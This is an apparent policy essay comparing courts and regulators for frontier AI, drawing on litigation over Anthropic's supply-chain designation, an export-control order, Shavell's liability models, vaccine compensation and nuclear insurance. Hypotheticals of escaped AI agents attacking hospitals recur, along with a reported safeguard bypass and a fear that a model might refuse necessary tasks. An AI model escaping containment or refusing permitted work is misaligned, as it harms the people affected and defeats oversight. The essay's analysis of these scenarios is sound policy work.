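Lin thought Hegseth's conduct contradicted his claim. He had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the product he then called a danger, and his department kept negotiating for a contract afterwards. She ruled that the designation broke the purchasing statute and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. She did not question the department's right to choose another supplier, and she rejected a separate claim that the measures violated the separation of powers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that the court issued a permanent injunction.

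Anthropic had to challenge the second designation separately, because the statute sends such cases directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In its petition, Anthropic (2026) points out that Hegseth's public directive came several days before the formal notice. The statute normally gives a supplier 30 days to respond, but lets officials act first in urgent national security cases.

In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime military purchasing (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September it ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon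 Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary.

The two courts applied different statutes. The first statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The second, which the appeals court applied, covers manipulation by any person, and the court did not require a malicious motive. It also rejected Anthropic's speech and due process claims. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that reasoning, almost any AI developer could be a supply chain risk, so officials have wide discretion over whom to designate.

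The surviving designation is much narrower than Hegseth's original announcement, which might have led contractors who read nothing else to drop Anthropic entirely. The designation lets the department remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Justice Department lawyers had already told the California court that contractors could use Claude for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

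### The export-control letter

Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most advanced model in June, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use. After Amazon reported a way around those safeguards, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all use of both models by foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic cut off every customer, presumably because it couldn't check their nationalities. The company responded that the bypass was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

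Commerce probably issued the order under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and software. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) doubts that the Act applies. When a customer in Paris sends questions to a model whose weights stay in an American data centre, it is unclear whether anything has been exported. Anthropic could have raised this in court, but the Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so the case would have been difficult as well as slow.

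Instead, Anthropic negotiated. On 26 June Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5, and four days later it withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models (Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*). OpenAI's Sam Altman supported extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

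For 18 days, federal officials decided who could use a frontier model, even though Congress had created no licensing system for AI. They acted faster than any lawsuit could have, but no independent body tested either Amazon's warning or Anthropic's reply. If other models did have the same weakness, the order treated one developer more harshly than its competitors and left much of the danger in place.

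### Acting first and hearing the company later

Due process does not always require a hearing before the government acts. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city inspectors destroy rotten poultry immediately, both because people might otherwise eat it and because the owner could sue afterwards. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court said judges should weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake, how much additional safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interest in acting without them.

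If Alder's agents have escaped and are breaking into hospitals, a regulator should be able to order Alder to stop before holding a hearing. In the dispute over Claude's military uses, by contrast, officials had been exchanging emails and draft contract terms with Anthropic since December, so they had time to show the company their evidence and read its reply. The June letter is an intermediate case. A working technique for turning Fable into a hacking tool would be urgent, but a day's consultation might have established whether competitors' models had the same fault.

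A later hearing also helps an AI developer less than it helped the owner of the poultry. Anthropic waited six months for one judgment and nearly seven for the other. Federal law generally does not let a company recover lost sales from the government when a court finds an agency's order unlawful. A developer that expects to lose months of business therefore has a strong reason to accept the government's terms, even if the order is unlawful.

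Mark and Scher consider due process a negligible obstacle to licensing, though they advise regulators to define when a developer becomes entitled to build or release a model. They are probably right about first applications, since a company without a licence has less to lose. A company that already relies on a licence has a much stronger claim to a hearing if officials move to suspend it. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court required a hearing before Georgia could suspend the driving licence of a clergyman whose work depended on his car.

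Congress could write an emergency power that takes account of this. It might let a regulator suspend a test or a model for seven days if the regulator gave written reasons within 24 hours. The regulator would need a judge's approval to extend the suspension. The order would have to cover every model the regulator knew had the same fault. Alder would still lose a week if the regulator was wrong, but it could put its case to a judge before the delay made its model obsolete.

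## Courts and regulators compared on knowledge, speed and cost

Where the Constitution allows either a court or a regulator to do a job, legislators have to decide which would do it better. The American economist Steven Shavell gave the standard answer in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which identifies four considerations: whether the company or the state knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

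Shavell (1983) formalised most of this in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. In his model, each company knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how the harm varies across companies, so it has to set one standard for all of them.

### Two firms and one precaution

Suppose a precaution costs $100 and removes a 1% chance of an accident. An accident would cause $4,000 of harm at firm A and $16,000 at firm B. The precaution prevents an average loss of $40 at A and $160 at B, so only B should take it.

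A regulator that knows only the average of the two expected losses, $100, cannot tell the firms apart. Liability avoids this problem because each firm compares the cost of the precaution with what it expects to pay in damages. But if B has only $5,000 in assets, it can't lose more than that in court, so it expects to pay 1% of $5,000, or $50, and doesn't take the precaution.

| Arrangement | Spending on precautions | Expected harm | Total cost |
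|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Regulator requires the precaution of both firms | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Regulator requires it of neither | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| Liability, and both firms can pay | $100 | $40 | $140 |
| Liability, but B has only $5,000 | $0 | $200 | $200 |

Liability gives B enough reason to act only if B has at least $10,000 in assets. The chance of not being sued has a similar effect. If B could pay in full but its victims sued only half the time, it would expect to pay $80 and would again not take the precaution. The two problems can also combine. With $12,000 in assets and an 80% chance of being sued, B would expect to pay $96, just under the cost of the precaution.

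Regulation does better than weakened liability if the average risk is high enough. If B's accident would cause $20,000 of harm, the average expected loss would be $120, and the regulator would require both firms to take the precaution. A's precaution would waste $60, but the total cost would be $200, compared with $240 under liability alone if B had only $5,000.

### A minimum standard with liability on top

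In Shavell's full model, companies can choose any level of care, and the best policy is often to combine regulation and liability. The regulator sets a minimum level of care, and the threat of liability leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. The minimum can therefore be lower than it would be under regulation alone.

Shavell gives an example in which an accident could cost anything from $10,000 to $100,000, depending on the company. A regulator acting alone would make every company spend $86.12 on care. The best minimum is lower when companies can pay most of the damages and victims usually sue:

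| Company's assets | Chance of a suit after harm | Best minimum | Companies that the minimum affects |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All |

In the last case, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make any company do more than the minimum, so liability adds nothing.

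The California, New York and Illinois statutes have roughly this structure, since they impose a few duties and leave negligence law in place. A legislature could go further and require every frontier developer to isolate its test computers. Liability would then give the developer whose model is best at hacking a reason to do more.

Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something the companies do not. In his example, companies think a hidden factor adds $10,000 to the harm, and the best minimum is $70. If the regulator knows the factor adds $20,000, the minimum should rise to $81. If the factor adds nothing, there should be no minimum, because the fear of liability already makes companies too careful. He assumes the information is too technical to pass on. Secrecy would have the same effect if an intelligence agency knew that a foreign state was trying to steal Alder's model weights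 but couldn't reveal how it knew.

It is less clear that frontier AI developers have the knowledge companies have in the model. Alder knows its safeguards and test results better than any official does, but it may have little idea how likely its agents are to escape. Liability makes a company act on its own estimate of the risk, so liability won't correct an estimate that is too optimistic. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists overconfidence among the frontier AI industry's problems. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the insurance he recommends, but overconfidence is a reasonable worry about any young industry.

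### Companies that cannot pay

A company without the money to pay for the harm it causes is "judgment-proof". In 2013, a runaway train carrying crude oil exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. The railway had C$25 million of liability insurance, a small fraction of the damage, and filed for bankruptcy within weeks.

Birch, with $40 million in revenue, would be in the same position after a billion-dollar accident. The largest AI developers could probably survive such an accident, but no developer could pay for the trillion-dollar catastrophe in Weil's example. The case for regulation therefore gets stronger as the possible harm grows, even for rich developers.

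Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) found that small companies had multiplied in hazardous American industries, apparently because larger ones wanted to keep liability away from their assets. Alder could run its most dangerous tests in a subsidiary that rented its computers and owned little. A court can sometimes make the parent pay, but a statute that made parent companies liable from the start would be more reliable.

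### What each system costs to run

Shavell left administrative costs out of his model but thought they favoured liability, because courts act only if harm occurs. Shavell (2012) develops this point in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, noting that officials usually check companies' compliance with safety rules even when nothing has gone wrong, while a negligence suit examines only the companies that have caused harm.

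Courts have the largest cost advantage over regulators when many companies each present a small risk. If a regulator inspects 1,000 workshops a year at $1,000 each, the inspections cost $1 million. If 1% of the workshops have an accident each year and each accident leads to a $20,000 lawsuit, the lawsuits cost $200,000.

Frontier AI is different because there are few companies to inspect and one accident could injure a great many people. Supervising five developers at $10 million each would cost $50 million a year. If an escaped agent led to 10,000 lawsuits at $50,000 each, the legal costs alone would be $500 million. Supervision would therefore pay for itself in legal costs if it prevented one such accident every ten years. Mass litigation can also be very wasteful. Stephen Carroll and colleagues at the RAND Corporation estimated in 2005 that injured people had received only about 42 cents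 of every dollar spent on American asbestos claims.

### Which institution is easier to subvert

In Shavell's model, companies pay what a court orders if they can. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) considers what happens when a company can bribe, intimidate or outlast the people who enforce the law. It seeks to explain why the United States turned from lawsuits to regulators between 1887 and 1917. Railways and manufacturers had become much richer than the people they injured, and they hired better lawyers and corrupted judges and juries. The families of workers killed in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and about 40% got nothing.

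In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, regulators can use smaller penalties than courts because they are more likely to catch a careless company. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million. An inspector has a 50% chance of noticing that it is missing, so a fine of just over $2 million is enough to make the company comply. Without the precaution there is a 2% chance of an accident, and with it the chance is 1%. Under negligence law the company pays only if it was careless and an accident happened, so damages must exceed $50 million:

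$1 million ÷ 2% = $50 million

Under strict liability, the company pays after any accident, and the precaution prevents only half of them. Damages must therefore exceed $100 million:

$1 million ÷ (2% − 1%) = $100 million

If the company can defeat any penalty by spending $10 million on delay and political pressure, it will do so to avoid the damages but not the fine. If the company grows tenfold and the precaution costs ten times as much, the fine has to exceed $20 million, and the company has reason to fight that too. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that lawsuits work best where law enforcement is strong and regulation works best where it is weaker. Where it is weakest, a state may do better to have no rule.

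The published version, by Glaeser and Shleifer (2003), claims only that private litigation "may be more vulnerable" than regulation. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a reply to Shleifer's work, argues that companies can subvert regulators as well as courts, so neither is always preferable.

The objection is a good one for AI, because the argument for regulators depends on their penalties being small and routine. A licence for a frontier model may be worth billions of dollars, so Alder would have as much reason to pressure the licensing authority as a court. It would also have only one authority to influence, rather than the many courts in which claimants can sue. The argument applies much better to small, frequent penalties for failing to keep test logs or admit an inspector.

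### Scherer's division of labour

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Scherer compares the strengths of legislatures, agencies and courts. Legislatures have the strongest democratic claim to decide how much risk the public should accept, and whether machines should ever take over certain military or police decisions. But legislators seldom have technical expertise, so he thinks they should set the aims and delegate the details.

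Agencies can employ specialists, investigate on their own initiative and act before anyone is hurt. Scherer warns that these advantages may shrink when a technology is new. The few people who understand it can earn far more in industry, and an expert on today's AI may be a poor judge of the next kind.

He considers courts well suited to establishing what happened in a single case, and more experienced than the other institutions at dividing responsibility among several companies. They are worse at judging a technology as a whole, because a jury hears far more about the person the technology injured than about the people it helped. Claimants' lawyers also choose cases that are likely to pay, which may not be the ones that would do most to reduce danger. For example, it is easier to sue over a death that followed months of recorded chatbot conversations than over a containment failure that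 has not yet hurt anyone.

Scherer proposes an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban them. A person injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence. Companies that sold an uncertified system would be strictly liable, and the victim could recover the whole loss from any one of them. If everyone responsible for a certified system was insolvent, the victim could claim from a public fund. The courts would decide whether the system that caused the harm was the one the agency had certified.

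*Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) gives an economic reason why it may be worth reducing or even removing a company's liability if a regulator has already examined the company. Courts make mistakes, and a company that fears a mistaken verdict may otherwise give up a useful project. But regulators make mistakes too, and without liability there is little chance to correct them.

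Scherer's proposal is safer in this respect, since a careless developer remains liable even with a certificate. It would still do little about accidents in testing, because its incentives target systems that companies offer for commercial sale or use. Nor would it deter a company like Birch, which could risk strict liability because it could never pay a large award.

### Years of litigation and months between models

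Courts and regulators both work much more slowly than AI developers release models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. At that pace, a developer would release about twelve models in three years, which is roughly how long the median federal civil case to reach trial has taken from filing in recent years, according to the courts' statistics. However, fewer than one federal civil case in a hundred reaches trial, and most end sooner in a settlement or dismissal.

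The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. The trial began almost three years later, and Judge Amit Mehta found against Google in August 2024. When he chose the remedies in September 2025, he had to consider competition from AI chatbots, which had barely figured in the case at the start.

Regulators can be slower still. The European Commission opened its case about Google's shopping service in November 2010 and imposed a fine of €2.42 billion in June 2017. Google's last appeal failed in September 2024, nearly 14 years after the case began. The Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in May 2009, and Intel finally defeated that fine in October 2024. Writing rules can also take years. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the federal workplace safety agency had taken an average of more than seven years to issue a standard.

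Scherer points out that a rule meant to prevent harm may arrive after the product has caused the harm or become obsolete. But the effect of delay depends on the remedy the claimant wants. A family seeking damages for a death loses little legally if the developer has since replaced the model, though waiting is hard on the family and witnesses forget. An order to fix a particular model may be worthless after three years, but an order to keep agents off the internet during testing would still be useful because it applies to whatever model the company is testing.

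Temporary orders can come much sooner. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash in March 2019, although several other countries had acted first. That year, the European Commission also ordered the chip maker Broadcom to suspend some of its contract terms less than four months after opening the case. It was the Commission's first such order in 18 years, so regulators may rarely use this power even when they have it. Courts can also issue restraining orders within days, but only after someone sues.

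### Expert evidence in ordinary courts

American judges usually hear from experts whom the parties have chosen and paid. Scherer argues that a party with enough money can find a qualified expert to support almost any position. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges have had to exclude expert evidence that rests on unreliable methods. This keeps out some bad science, but a jury may still hear two respectable experts who disagree.

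Federal judges can also appoint their own experts. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging (1993) surveyed judges for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, and found that only about a fifth of those who replied had ever appointed one.

Court-appointed experts can help judges assess scientific claims, as they did in the litigation over silicone breast implants. In 1996, Judge Sam Pointer, who was coordinating thousands of the suits, appointed a panel of four scientists to assess claims that implants caused immune system diseases. The panel reported two years later that it had found no convincing evidence of a link, but by then Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, had already filed for bankruptcy.

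A similar panel could help a judge in a case about escaped agents, for example by explaining which containment methods were available at the time. It would have less evidence than Pointer's scientists, who could draw on large studies of women with and without implants. Like an AI tribunal, the panel would need specialists with no ties to the defendant or its competitors.

A judge may instead appoint a special master, a person who handles part of a case for the judge. In 1997, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson asked the law professor Lawrence Lessig to investigate the technical and legal questions in a dispute between Microsoft and the Justice Department. An appeals court cancelled the appointment the next year because Jackson had handed over the main issues in the case instead of a supporting task. An AI developer might therefore have to let a special master supervise access to its test logs,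 but could object if the master also decided whether its tests had been reasonable.

### Specialised courts and the charge of narrowness

Congress created the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in 1982 and sent it nearly all patent appeals, which had gone to regional courts that often disagreed. This gave inventors and their competitors a single set of precedents, from judges who see many technical disputes. Ordinary trial judges and juries still hear the cases first.

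Critics say that the court became too narrow and too friendly to patent owners. Matthew Henry and John Turner (2006) found that it was much less willing than the earlier appeals courts to uphold trial judges' decisions that patents were invalid. The new court was not necessarily wrong, since the earlier ones may have been too hostile to patents, but the US Supreme Court has repeatedly corrected it. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the justices unanimously rejected its practice of granting injunctions almost automatically to patent owners who won. A year later, in *KSR v. Teleflex*, they rejected its rigid test for deciding whether an invention was obvious.

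Diane Wood, a federal appeals judge in Chicago, proposed in 2013 that parties should be able to take patent appeals to the regional courts again. A single specialised court lacks two benefits of having several courts consider the same question. One court can learn from another's mistakes, and the Supreme Court can see from their disagreements which questions need an answer.

The danger of narrowness would probably be greater in an AI court than in a patent court. Large technology companies own patents and face claims from other patent owners, so they have reasons to want rules that are fair to both sides. Frontier AI developers, however, would nearly always be defendants. The same few companies would appear before the same judges year after year, while most claimants would appear once. A safer way to copy the Federal Circuit would be to keep AI trials in ordinary courts and send only the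 appeals to one court that also hears cases on other subjects.

### Compensation for vaccine injuries

In the early 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines drove two of the three American manufacturers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough out of the market. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which set up a compensation programme funded by a 75-cent tax for each disease a dose protects against.

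A person who believes that a vaccine injured them files a claim against the government in the US Court of Federal Claims. Government doctors review the medical records, and one of the programme's special masters decides the case. The claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless. An official table lists injuries and the period in which each must appear. It has long included anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, within four hours of certain vaccines. If the injury matches the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. If it does not match, the claimant has to prove that the vaccine caused it.

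Under the 1986 Act, successful claimants could receive medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The programme also pays the lawyers of unsuccessful claimants who had a reasonable basis for their claim. A claimant may reject the decision and sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the Act bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

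The programme has paid more than $5 billion since 1988, and roughly half of the claims it has decided have succeeded. It has been less successful on speed. The Act gives a special master 240 days to decide, after which the claimant may leave and sue, but the Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. The Act allowed only eight special masters, who were receiving more than a thousand claims a year by the late 2010s. They also had to handle over 5,000 claims that vaccines had caused autism, which they rejected in a series of test cases.

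The table is the most useful part to copy for AI, but it would work only for harms with a recognisable pattern. Suppose a developer's logs show that its agent entered a company's computers, and the company reports damage within 30 days. A compensation fund could presume that the agent caused the damage and pay without a trial. Nobody could yet write a similar entry for suicide after conversations with a chatbot, because many people at risk of suicide use chatbots and researchers cannot say how often the conversations cause a suicide.

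The vaccine tax would be a bad model because it is the same for careful and careless manufacturers. This does limited damage with vaccines because the Food and Drug Administration must approve each one before doctors can use it. The United States doesn't require such approval for frontier models, so a no-fault programme that replaced lawsuits would leave developers with much less reason to take care. Legislators could instead charge each developer according to its past incidents, or let the fund recover its payments from negligent developers.

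### The nuclear insurance pool

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with accidents that no single company could pay for. American nuclear operators now provide the money in two stages. Since 2024, the operator of each large plant has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to about $158 million for each reactor at the rate set in 2023. With 95 reactors, the second stage would raise about $15 billion:

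95 × $158 million ≈ $15 billion

The operators' liability ends there, apart from a small surcharge for legal costs. Congress has promised to consider further compensation but has not committed a sum. The Supreme Court upheld the principle of a limit in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), partly because victims gained more certain compensation in return.

The insurance covers anyone who may be legally responsible, including suppliers, so victims can find someone able to pay without first working out which company caused the accident. All claims go to the federal court for the district where the accident happened, which normally applies that state's law. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator also gives up the defence that it was not at fault.

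After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Price-Anderson Act made money available quickly. Insurers began paying the living costs of evacuated families within days, and eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the accident was not an extraordinary occurrence, and people who blamed it for their cancers had to prove that radiation was the cause. The Act did not make that scientific question any easier, and some of their claims were still in court more than 20 years later.

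The limit on liability weakens the incentive to take care, just as low assets do in Shavell's model. Suppose a $10 million precaution would remove a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion accident, saving the public $100 million on average. An operator that considered only its own $158 million contribution would save an average of $158,000. If the accident would also destroy a plant worth $5 billion, the operator would save another $5 million on average, but the combined savings would still be too small to justify the precaution. The nuclear industry relies on licences and resident inspectors to make up for this weak incentive. An AI developer would have even less reason to take the precaution, because it would usually still have its model after an accident.

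An insurance pool could give developers a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from one company to inspect another's plants. Trout recommends something similar for AI: a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers, that would cover a few large companies for catastrophic risks. He expects legislators would have to require it, because it is unlikely to form on its own.

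The small number of frontier developers makes this harder. Five companies would have to contribute $3 billion each to match the second stage of the nuclear pool, and an accident that bankrupted one would leave only four to pay. Alder would also be reluctant to let Cedar's engineers inspect its training methods because the two companies compete, whereas nuclear operators in different regions seldom compete for customers. The pool could instead hire its own inspectors and forbid them to share what they learned.

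Legislators could copy the single court without limiting liability. If an escaped agent damaged hospitals in 30 states, one judge could oversee disclosure of the developer's records, appoint one panel of experts and divide the available money fairly before the earliest claimants took it all. Congress would have to choose the court differently, however, because an AI accident may have no single location. The district where the developer has its headquarters would be the obvious choice, though jurors there might be more sympathetic to a large local employer.
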